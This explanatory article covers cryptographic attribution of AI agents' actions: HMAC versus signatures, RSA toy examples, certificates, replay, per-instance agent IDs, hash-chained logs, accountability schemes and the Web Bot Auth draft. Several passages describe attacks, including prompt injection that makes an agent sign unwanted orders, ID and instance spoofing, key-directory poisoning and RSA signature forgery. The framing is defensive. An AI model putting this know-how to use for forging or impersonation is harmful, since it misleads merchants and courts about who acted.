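# Digital signatures and cryptographic authentication for attributing AI agent actions

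## Choosing between a signature and a message authentication code

Cryptographic attribution uses secret keys to establish who is responsible for an action. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf, can send requests, buy goods and publish images, and each of these actions may later need to be attributed to someone. For example, suppose a shop receives an order for twelve monitors from an agent acting for a small design studio, and ships them. A month later the studio denies having ordered anything, and the shop has to show a bank or a court where the order came from.

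The text of the order doesn't show who sent it, because anyone could have typed it, including the shop. The shop needs something attached to the text that only certain parties could have produced. This could be a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag made and checked with one secret key that the sender and receiver share. It could also be a digital signature, a value that the sender makes with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check against the message. Either one lets the shop detect a forged or altered order on arrival, but they differ in what the shop can later show to someone else.

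### How the two work

Both start from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. If someone changes "twelve" to "twenty" in the order, roughly half the bits of the digest flip. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find a message with a given digest, or any two messages with the same digest. But a digest is no evidence of origin, because a hash function has no key and a forger who rewrites the order can compute a new digest.

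A MAC mixes a key into the computation. The standard way to do so is HMAC:

$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K, m) = H\big((K' \oplus opad) \,\|\, H((K' \oplus ipad) \,\|\, m)\big)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and *m* the message. *K′* is the shared key *K*, padded with zeros to the hash function's block length (64 bytes for SHA-256); a key longer than that is hashed first. The sign ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ⊕ combines them bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. The constant *ipad* repeats the hexadecimal byte 36, and *opad* repeats 5c. The outer hash prevents an attack that would work on a plain *H(K ‖ m)*. SHA-256 processes a message block by block and outputs its whole internal state, so an eavesdropper could continue the computation from where the sender stopped and get a valid tag for the order with extra text added, without learning *K*. To check a tag, the shop recomputes it with its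 own copy of *K* and compares the two.

A signature scheme consists of three operations:

- Generate keys: produce a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which the signer hands out.
- Sign: from the private key and a message, compute a signature.
- Verify: from the public key, the message and the signature, answer yes or no.

Cryptographers define "unforgeable" through a game. The attacker holds the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. It wins if it then produces a valid signature on a message it never submitted. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with feasible computing power wins with more than a negligible chance. (The game for MACs is the same, with tags instead of signatures and no public key.)

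That allowance suits AI agents, though it may look too generous to the attacker, because web pages and trading partners do influence what an agent signs. But the definition protects only messages that the signer did not sign, so if a malicious page causes the studio's agent to sign an order for twelve monitors, the signature is not a forgery.

### A signature small enough to check by hand

A example with small numbers shows how RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in wide use, generates keys. The agent's deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system and serves it to users, picks the primes 61 and 53, multiplies them to get *n* = 3233, and picks a public exponent *e* = 17. The private exponent is *d* = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. The public key is the pair (3233, 17).

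Suppose the order has the digest 65. The agent signs by computing

$$65^{2753} \bmod 3233 = 588$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The shop receives the order and the number 588, works out the digest for itself, and checks:

$$588^{17} \bmod 3233 = 65$$

The numbers match, so the shop accepts the order. If someone changes the order to twenty monitors, its digest becomes, say, 66. The signature still yields 65, so verification fails. Producing a valid signature for 66 requires *d*, and the obvious way to find *d* is to factor 3233 into primes.

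Factoring 3233 takes a minute, but a real modulus today has at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits. The toy scheme has a second weakness that larger numbers alone would not fix. Anyone who has seen 588, the signature on the digest 65, can square it without knowing *d*. The result, 588² mod 3233 = 3046, is a valid signature on the digest 992, because 65² mod 3233 = 992. The forger then needs to find an order whose digest is 992, which is easy when only 3,233 digests exist. Real schemes use long digests and also pad them, setting each digest in a prescribed format that fills the full width of *n*. The product of two correctly padded values is almost never correctly padded.

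### Who has to be convinced

Suppose the shop and the deployer had used HMAC. On the day of the order, the tag would convince the shop that the order came from the deployer's side, because only the two parties hold *K* and the shop knows it didn't make the tag itself. In court, the judge could recompute the tag and find it correct, but this wouldn't prove who made it. The shop also holds *K*, so it could have written and tagged the order itself, and it has no way to show that it didn't. The judge would also need *K* to check the tag, and could then make valid tags too.

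With a signature, the shop holds only the public key, which lets it check orders but not sign them. The signature can serve as evidence because the shop can give it, along with the order and the public key, to a bank, an auditor or a judge, who can each repeat the check without trusting the shop.

A MAC is still the right choice when no outsider will ever need proof of who sent a message. If one company runs both the agent and the tool server it calls, a tag is enough to reject messages from outsiders, and there are no separate parties to dispute which end sent a message. HMAC is also much faster than signing, and its tag is 32 bytes with SHA-256, compared with 256 bytes for a 2,048-bit RSA signature. Some parties, such as those in a confidential negotiation, prefer a MAC because the recipient can verify a message but can't prove to anyone else who sent it.

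Shared keys scale badly between strangers. A thousand agents dealing with a thousand shops would need a million shared keys, but only a thousand key pairs if the agents used signatures. Meunier and Major (2026) rule out shared secrets in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, their draft standard for agents' web requests, because an agent and a website may have no prior relationship. C2PA, the standard for provenance information in media files, also relies on signatures because a published image can reach anyone.

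### What can go wrong with a sound key

A successful check ties the order to a private key, but the shop still has to learn whose key it is. It usually does so from a certificate, a signed statement by an issuer that a public key belongs to a named holder. The shop then depends on the issuer, whose own key is usually certified by a "root" issuer that browsers trust directly. If browsers stop trusting a root, the certificates that depend on it lose their trust too. In October 2026, Mozilla and Google confirmed the compromise of eight signing keys belonging to the certificate issuer eMudhra, and both decided to drop the root above those keys from their browsers (The Hacker News, 2026). By Chrome's count, about 30,800 unexpired certificates depended on that root, including those of honest holders.

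Certificates expire, which limits the damage from an unnoticed error or theft. Signatures made before expiry can still be useful evidence, but anyone settling a later dispute must establish whether the certificate was valid when the agent signed. A time that the signer wrote into the message is weak evidence of this, since someone who steals the key can write any time. An independent timestamp or log entry is better.

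Revocation means announcing, before a key or certificate expires, that it must no longer be trusted. It protects only those who check for the announcement. A shop that keeps an old copy of the certificate and never checks whether it has been revoked will keep accepting orders that a thief signs with the stolen key.

Replay also works without breaking the cryptography. Someone copies the validly signed order and sends it again, and the shop ships another twelve monitors. Meunier and Major state that a signed request can still be replayed, within limits set by its lifetime and by the parts of the message that the signature covers. The usual remedy is for the sender to include in the signed text the recipient, the time and a number used only once, and for the recipient to refuse repeats.

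Key theft is the worst case, because a thief's signatures look exactly like the owner's. Special hardware can keep a private key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the agent's machine can still use the hardware to sign. A dishonest studio that regrets an order can also falsely claim that someone stole its key, and the signature alone cannot disprove this.

### From the act to the party who answers for it

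The shop wants to attribute the order, which takes more than matching it to a key. It wants to establish which key, which agent and which responsible party are behind the order, and often whether that party intended it. The studio, which is the principal (the party on whose behalf the agent acts), can dispute any of these four links.

| Link | What the studio might say | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
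| Action to key | "The shop changed the quantity." | The signature |
| Key to agent | "Some other agent used that key." | A certificate or published key, and the deployer's records of who could use it |
| Agent to responsible party | "That agent was not working for us." | Account records, contracts, a verified customer identity |
| Responsible party to intent | "We asked for a price, not a purchase." | A record of what the studio authorised, and of what the agent read and did |

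A valid signature shows only that a holder of a published key signed the covered parts of the message. As Meunier and Major acknowledge of their own protocol, it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the third link "thin" identification, which means tying every action of an AI to some human principal. They compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. In their opening story, a household's agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and the swarm uses a defence contractor's network without permission. The investigation leads to an agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude, but nobody claims that agent. A name that an agent gives itself fails at the first link. If the agent had signed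 its decision, investigators would have had a key to trace, but they would still have had to find a responsible person.

The term "non-repudiation" overstates how much of this chain a signature establishes. Engineers use it to mean that a signer cannot credibly deny having signed, which holds only if the scheme is sound, nobody stole the key and the key was valid at the time of signing. In law, to repudiate an order is to deny being bound by it, and a person can do that even when the signature is genuine, for example by pleading fraud or an agent's lack of authority. The studio's last three denials in the table are all compatible with a perfect signature. When a vendor advertises non-repudiation for agent transactions, a buyer should therefore read it as "evidence that this key signed this text" and ask what supports the other three links. The last link is especially vulnerable with AI agents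 because of prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads changes what the agent does. An injected agent still signs correctly with its own key, even though its principal did not want the action.

### How firm the first link is

The first link depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to break it. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number, the second record in 16 days. Ivezic still considers 2,048-bit numbers out of reach of ordinary computers.

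Forging a signature can take less computation than factoring. In an attack first published in 2007, a much more elaborate relative of the squaring trick above, the attacker collects signatures on a huge number of chosen values and combines them into one that the signer never made. In September 2026 researchers carried it out against a 1,024-bit key, using the equivalent of 1,380 years of work on a single processor core over five months. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, stressed that the attack does not recover the private key and works only on signatures without padding.

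The second of those assurances soon needed a qualification. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that in November two AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with academic cryptographers, repeated the forgery on the same key in under four days, using 391 core-years of computing. Most of the gain came from better code. The attack still needs about four billion responses from the signing service, and the team ran it against a software stand-in for a signing device. But they also found that one common padding format gives no extra protection if the party requesting signatures controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes to be signed. For that case they checked only the mathematical conversion and did not produce a complete forgery. The attack does not apply to a device that hashes the message itself. An agent's signing service should therefore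 accept the whole order and hash it internally, and should never sign a ready-made block that the caller supplies.

A companion paper from DeepMind describes a method that would, in theory, cut the computation needed to factor each further 1,024-bit key about thirtyfold, after a shared preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key. Nobody has implemented it. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure, though TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* notes that the September technique lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. US federal guidance has long barred new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows people to verify old signatures. Anyone who relies on one of these old signatures as evidence should now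 want other evidence to support it.

The December news is harder to assess because the people who know the details are withholding them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm, so the statement does not show whether any signature scheme in use is affected. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public, and both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption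 warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke before the companies released their statement.

The NSA also told operators of classified and military systems to remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the agency does not call those methods broken in its guidance and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary option when an upgrade has to wait. A presidential order from June sets 2031 as the deadline for post-quantum signatures on high-value federal systems.

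Quantum computers were the original reason for the move. A large enough one, which does not yet exist, could factor *n*, compute *d* and sign as anyone. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million noisy qubits, its error-prone basic units, could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. A 2019 estimate that he co-wrote had called for 20 million.

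Researchers have had less time to attack the post-quantum replacements. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, researchers using one of the company's models significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. Later work by the company lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that issued ML-DSA, assessed those results, remains confident in its standards and urges organisations to move to them faster. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions but has much larger signatures.

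*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them, which seems the right practical lesson for someone setting up attribution now. Signatures meant as evidence must also remain convincing after their scheme is broken, because a dispute may come years after the order. If the studio's scheme is broken in 2030, anyone could then forge an order dated 2026, and the signature would no longer distinguish the genuine order from the forgery. The shop can guard against this by having an independent party timestamp the signed order while the scheme is still secure, and by renewing that timestamp under a newer scheme before the old one fails.

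## Deciding whom an agent's key identifies

A valid signature on the studio's order shows the shop which key signed it, and what else the shop can learn depends on what that key identifies. The key could identify the deployer, one of the deployer's AI systems, the principal, or a single instance, meaning one running copy of a system with its own user and history (roughly one chat session). Someone has to choose among these before the agent sends its first order.

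| The key stands for | What the shop learns | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Which company ran the agent | Which customer the agent was serving |
| A system | Which product and version acted | Which of perhaps millions of sessions acted |
| An instance | Which session placed the order | Who was using that session |
| The principal | That the order came under the studio's name | Which of the studio's agents acted, and on what instructions |

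A deployer that runs a million sessions can use one key for all of them and name the session in each signed text with an agent identifier (agent ID). An agent ID is a label on an agent's outputs that shows which agent made them and can link to further information. The shop then relies on the deployer to name the right session. Giving every session its own key would not remove that reliance, because the sessions run on the deployer's machines and the deployer could usually sign with any of their keys. For most deployers, one well-guarded key and a precise label are probably better than a separate key for each session.

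### What the label carries

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, set out three decisions for anyone who designs such a label.

- Which outputs carry it? A web request can carry the label in a header line and an image can carry it as a watermark, though a determined user can often strip a watermark. Some outputs matter more than others, so a designer might label every purchase but only those requests for computing power that exceed some amount.
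- Who can see it? For a payment, this could be the bank, the other party, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or any combination of them. Other agents may need to see it too.
- How specific is it? A label that means only "an AI agent was involved" is enough for a law that makes bots disclose themselves. The shop needs one that points to a particular agent.

The label can also link to an "agent card", a set of background information. Part of the card covers the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. Another part records who or what started the specific instance, its goal, the tools it can use and its permissions. The card can also list the parties involved, such as the user, the developers and the provider of the computers. If the studio's card had listed a spending limit, the shop could have refused an order that exceeded it.

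The label and the card identify the agent, but an investigator also needs activity logs, which record the agent's inputs and outputs. The shop can log only the requests it received, while the deployer can log the whole session, including whether someone at the studio typed "order twelve monitors" or the agent picked up that instruction from a web page. The deployer's logs are therefore the best evidence on the last link in the chain, whether the responsible party intended the action.

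Many business customers don't want their deployer to keep such logs, and deployers sell services that promise not to. One such service from Google, cited in *Visibility into AI Agents*, kept logs for 72 hours. The studio disputed its order after a month, by which time a service like that would have deleted the logs.

### Naming one instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the most specific kind of label, one for each instance of an AI system. The label works like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance record. Two sessions of the same system can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. Existing labels rarely distinguish between such sessions. An API token, the password-like string that a program presents to an online service, usually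 identifies a user or device to that service alone, so it can't be used to connect what an agent did at a shop with what it did at a bank.

An ID in this scheme consists of a unique identifier and attributes, which are any facts that someone dealing with the instance might want. The identifier is a string of the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, so the studio's agent might be `officebuyer-4:8c21f0`. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes: a system card (the developer's published description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's parents and children.

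Deployers need rules for when an ID changes. A new chat gets a new instance ID, while a saved chat that the user reopens keeps its old one, since its history still helps explain its behaviour. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. A fine-tuned system, meaning one trained further for a special purpose, gets a new system ID. These rules have gaps, because a user can paste an old conversation into a new chat without creating a link between them, or combine two deployers' models in a program that neither deployer can see.

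### Three attacks on an ID

Four things must be true before the shop can trust the ID on an order:

1. The ID that arrived is the one its author created.
2. The claimed author really did create it.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that sent the order.
4. The shop trusts the author.

An attacker can tamper with the ID on its way to the shop. The proposed defence is TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections and detects changes in transit. But TLS protects the ID only while it travels, and it gives the shop no evidence to show a judge later.

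In ID spoofing, an attacker invents an ID and claims that the deployer issued it. The deployer can prevent this by signing its IDs with a key that a certificate ties to its name. The signature also exposes tampering, even long after the order has arrived.

Instance spoofing is harder to stop. The attacker copies a genuine, signed ID and attaches it to an order from a different agent. The signature is still valid because the ID hasn't changed. To prevent this, the deployer has to sign the ID together with the output it belongs to, so that the signature won't verify with any other output. C2PA does something similar for media files.

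Cryptography can't determine whether the fourth condition is met. Even an honest deployer can attach wrong information to an ID. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but hadn't updated the system card since the model's first release.

### Tracing a scam call

Chan and colleagues show what the parent and child links are for with an imagined case. A user tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and each of them calls victims through a telephone service that requires an ID. The police could then work backwards:

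1. A victim reports a call, and the telephone company finds its call detail record, which includes the sub-agent's ID.
2. The ID gives the police the name of the sub-agent's deployer and the ID of the parent agent.
3. With a warrant if necessary, the police obtain the sub-agent's log from its deployer and confirm that the parent gave the instructions.
4. The parent's deployer provides the parent's log, in which the user asks for the scam.
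5. The same deployer matches the parent instance to a customer account, and so to a user.

This requires records from at least two organisations, and more if the agents ran with different deployers. If one of them has deleted its records, the trace stops there. A sub-agent may exist for only ten minutes, but its victim may take three months to notice the fraud, so the organisations have to keep records long enough for victims to notice. The deployers must also keep their old public keys and certificates, and evidence of when each was valid, or nobody will be able to check the signatures on the IDs.

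The parent agent's deployer should sign a statement that the parent created the sub-agent. Otherwise, a sub-agent could name any agent as its parent, and a scammer could direct the police to a stranger's agent.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs might only save time in this case, because the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses. The scammer could also choose deployers that issue no IDs, so the telephone service has to require them.

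### Showing that nobody rewrote the log

The deployer holds most of these records and may also be the party with something to hide. A hash-chained log makes later changes detectable. Each time the deployer adds an entry, it computes a digest from the new entry and the previous digest:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the digest before it, and *H* and ‖ are the hash function and joining sign from the HMAC formula. Suppose entry 40 in the studio's session reads "get a price for twelve monitors", and the deployer later changes "get a price for" to "order". Digest 40 changes, so digest 41 changes too, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who kept a copy of a later digest will find that their copy no longer matches the log.

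But if nobody outside has a copy, the deployer can recompute every digest from entry 40 onwards. It therefore has to send its latest digest to an independent party regularly, say every hour to a timestamping service. It can then rewrite only what it has added since it last sent a digest, and it can't quietly cut off the end of the log either. A chain can't show that an entry was true when the deployer wrote it, or that the deployer logged everything. The shop's own record of the order helps check both.

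### Who answers for the agent

The scam trace ends at a customer account, which may be in a false name. Two proposals from 2026 aim to link every agent to a real person, but they differ on who may learn that person's name.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for agents, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The company's managing AI would hold a master key and use it to issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A seller would check that the token is genuine and covers the order. If something went wrong, an investigator could trace the token back to the master key, the company and its owners.

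The proposal would also change the law on authority. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not argue this about an AI that used its credentials, because the law would recognise no actor below the company. The studio could no longer argue that it had only asked its agent for a price, even if a malicious web page had misled the agent into making a purchase. This is harsh on the studio, but it gives the owners a strong reason to issue narrow tokens. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested in the company, so a victim might identify them and still collect very little.

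China has built a national system that hides the principal's name from everyone the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for organisations that built or run parts of the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no results from use.

A person first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a face check. The ministry keeps the name and passes only a reference number to the State Information Center (SIC), a separate government body. The person then registers each agent's public key with SIC, which issues a credential confirming that a verified principal registered the key. When a service requires proof, the agent generates a new proof from the credential for each call, and the service stores it. Neither government body can link an agent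 to a name alone, so to unmask someone, a legal authority has to compel SIC to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

Neither agency can unmask a user alone, but both belong to the same state. He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier prevents an authority from unmasking a user by compelling both agencies, that neither agency notifies the person, and that no overseer can currently join the two agencies' logs to check a complete trace. They also concede that a cryptographic version, in which a set number of separate parties must cooperate to reveal a name, would resist abuse better. That version would require rebuilding the national identity service.

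With an A-corp, the shop can look up the owners and sue. In the Chinese system, it can't identify its customer by itself and has to persuade the authorities to begin a trace, which seems like too much effort for a dispute over twelve monitors. But the studio may have good reasons not to tell every shop and platform who it is. He and colleagues defend their design only where businesses threaten people's privacy more than the state does and where courts restrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to judge whether China meets those conditions.

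Official guidance mostly calls for accountability without choosing between such designs. Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, organisations should track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each. In the United States, NIST has launched a standards initiative for agents, and its cybersecurity centre argues that the benefits of agents depend on working out how identification and authorisation apply to them. China's internet regulator calls for a central platform for looking up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

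### Borrowed, missing and stolen IDs

People can lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance, since a borrower could ruin the lender's reputation, but they see no good way to stop someone from buying goods with a valid ID and passing them on, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. In the Chinese system, the lending can be more organised, because someone can pay or coerce a stranger to pass the identity check, and that stranger can then register any number of agents without another check. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, like those that other real-name systems have produced. A trace would still reach a real person, and the police could ask that person who paid. If sub-agents share their parent's key, however, a trace reaches the whole group and can't show which member acted.

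Agents that people run themselves may have no ID at all. Suppose the order for the monitors had come from a freely downloadable model on somebody's laptop. No deployer would hold a log or a customer account, and the laptop's owner could delete everything the agent wrote. The shop's best leads would be the payment and the delivery address. Both papers by Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates automatically, as a model for making IDs easy to get for self-run agents. But an automatic issuer like this checks only who controls a key or a web address, so the ID would not tell the shop whom to sue.

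The other reply is to refuse or slow down agents without IDs, and to ask the companies that rent out computers to check on their largest customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that this could push people towards a few approved deployers, and that an agent can avoid the rule by using a website the way a human visitor would. *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems* both suggest starting with high-risk uses. The second paper's examples are large payments and services that contact people, and it would still let agents without IDs use services under restrictions such as rate limits.

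Stolen IDs can put innocent people under suspicion. If a thief's agent sends spam under the studio's ID, the studio may lack the money or expertise to show what happened. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that an ID should not be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation, and that everyone who can see an ID should learn when someone has compromised it. Separate records also help. If the shop's log contains an order missing from the deployer's log, an investigator has reason to suspect theft or an omission by the deployer.

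The hardest objection to answer is surveillance. As people delegate more to agents, a record of what an agent did becomes a record of what its user did. Services could compare the IDs they have seen, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites. Hiding the user's name gives limited protection, because an agent that books appointments for one household soon reveals whose agent it is. Designers can limit surveillance by showing each party only the attributes it needs and by releasing identifiable records only for a stated, compelling reason. A deployer could also give an agent a different ID for each service, as the Chinese ministry does with its reference numbers for people. But then a shop, a bank and a forum having trouble with the same agent could not tell that it was the same one, and only the deployer could connect their complaints.

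## Signing and checking an agent's requests and purchases

Before the studio's agent can order monitors, it has to load the shop's web pages, and the shop may want to know who is loading them. Websites have long relied on the user-agent string, a line of text in which the visiting program identifies itself, and the network address the visit comes from. But any program can copy another's user-agent string, and cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them.

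Web Bot Auth, a draft standard by Meunier and Major, provides a signature on each request. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but its details may still change.

### How a website checks a request

In the draft's example, an agent asks the host `origin.example.com` for one page and adds three lines to its request.

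| Line | Content in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address `signer.example.com` | Shows where the agent's public keys are |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts (the host name and the Signature-Agent line), a start time of 1700000000, an expiry time of 1700011111 and a key ID | Sets what the signature covers and for how long |
| Signature | A string of characters | Is the signature itself |

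The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours, from the evening of 14 November 2023.

The website then does the following:

1. It goes to `signer.example.com` and fetches the key directory, a list of public keys at a fixed path there.
2. It picks the key that matches the key ID. The ID is a SHA-256 digest of the key, so an agent can't choose it freely.
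3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, verifies the signature and checks the times.
4. It keeps a copy of the directory, so that it doesn't have to fetch the keys again for every request.

The site has now verified that someone holding a key published at `signer.example.com` signed those parts of the request. It identifies the agent by that address, so a deployer can replace its keys and sites will still recognise the agent.

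A site has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stores keys by ID alone, an attacker could publish a key at its own address, let the site fetch it, and then send requests that point to a well-known company's address. The site would find the key in its store, verify the signature, and attribute the request to the company. The company couldn't detect this, because the site would never contact the company's directory.

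### Signing enough of the request

The example signature covers the host name but not the page. Until it expires, anyone with a copy can attach it to a request for any other page on that host. They can also attach it to a request that submits a form, with whatever contents they like. If the studio's agent signed its requests this way, someone could copy the signature from a page view at nine in the morning and use it to order twelve monitors at noon.

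Encryption in transit keeps most outsiders from copying the signature, but the shop receives it with every request and could attach it to an order the shop had written itself. In a dispute with the studio, such a signature would be no better as evidence than a MAC.

An agent can narrow what a copied signature is good for by signing more:

- The method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting something.
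- The page's path, or its full address. The full address also covers search terms and other parameters, but the signature breaks if a server along the way reorders them.
- A digest of the request's body, where the text of an order would be. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests have no body, and because an agent would have to hold a whole body in memory before sending it.
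- A number used only once, provided that the site keeps a record of the numbers it has seen.

The agent can also shorten the validity period. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare, which checks these signatures for the many websites behind its network, suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated numbers. Very short periods cause failures when the two computers' clocks disagree. An agent reading a product page probably needs to sign only the host name and a short expiry, but an agent that places an order should sign everything on the list.

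The draft forbids HMAC, which relies on a shared key, although the general standard for signing web requests allows it. Meunier and Major object that shared keys are hard to exchange with strangers, break non-repudiation and make auditing difficult. They also advise against using one key for unrelated agents, because a site could not tell the agents apart.

### Removing a stolen key

The draft has no way to revoke a key. A deployer that discovers a stolen key can only remove it from its directory and wait for websites to refresh their copies. The sample directory in the draft lets sites cache a copy for one day. If the deployer removes the key a minute after a shop fetched the directory, the shop can keep accepting the thief's signatures for almost 24 hours.

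Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only measure that works faster. Short lifetimes stop someone who copied a signature, but a thief who has the key can sign new requests with new times. A deployer worried about theft should therefore also shorten the time that sites store its directory, although they will then have to fetch it more often. Even then, a site that can't reach the directory keeps its old copy, because otherwise an outage at the deployer would disable all its keys at once.

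Once a key is removed from the directory, a judge in a later dispute can't fetch it, so the shop should have an independent party fetch and timestamp the directory while the key is still listed.

### Who signs now

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests at the end of 2025. For 21 of the 30, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check, while six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked human. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may have behaved differently from their documentation.

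More companies now sign their agents' requests, though not consistently. On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its agents' signatures, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs only some Google-Agent requests, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. For sites that can't delay their responses, it suggests responding before checking the signature, then penalising the sender's later requests if the check fails. This is reasonable for page views but not for orders that a shop is about to ship.

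Rijo also lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, among the signers. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch now support the protocol, and Visa and Mastercard have built their agent payment schemes on the same foundation.

In many of these cases the signature identifies a platform that serves many customers. Amazon signs with one key for the whole service and plans separate keys for customers later. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as agents that an end user directs but whose requests are signed by the infrastructure or remote browser they use. The shop would learn which platform the studio's agent ran on, but not that the studio was using it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a hashed user ID to act against one account behind a shared agent. This lets the shop block a troublesome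 customer without blocking everyone else on the platform, though it still doesn't learn who the customer is.

### Unsigned requests and scripts with keys

Most web requests carry no signature, so a missing one isn't evidence that the sender is human or is hiding something. The sender could be a person, an agent whose deployer doesn't sign, or one of Google's agents whose request Google chose not to sign. A site may still refuse unsigned orders. If it receives a signature but can't fetch the key to check it, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as "unverified", separately from requests whose signature fails.

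A valid signature doesn't show that an AI model was involved. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a signature authenticates an identity, and an ordinary script can use that identity too. A script with the deployer's key could flood a site with junk requests that would all pass as the agent's. The deployer would still have to explain how the script got the key, but an investigator who assumed that a model had chosen those actions would be wrong.

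Xu and Li tested a challenge that a site could set before letting a client in. The site fills a long report with randomly chosen names and values and asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. Each answer used about 1,650 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and usually took a few seconds.

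Xu and Li acknowledge that a client can get around this test by using a model to pass the challenge and then letting a script do the rest. Their proposed scoring system gives the top score to any client that passes the challenge or presents a verified declaration that it is an agent, such as a Web Bot Auth signature, so a script that holds the signing key could skip the challenge. Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents by how they browse. Their four statistical classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, but the data came from only three shopping tasks and twelve human participants, and a script that imitates an agent's behaviour might fool the classifiers.

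### Authorising a purchase

Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent loads a page through a remote browser, and the agent and the browser both sign the request. The browser's signature shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the forwarding. In the monitor purchase, the shop needs evidence that the studio allowed the purchase, which Web Bot Auth does not provide.

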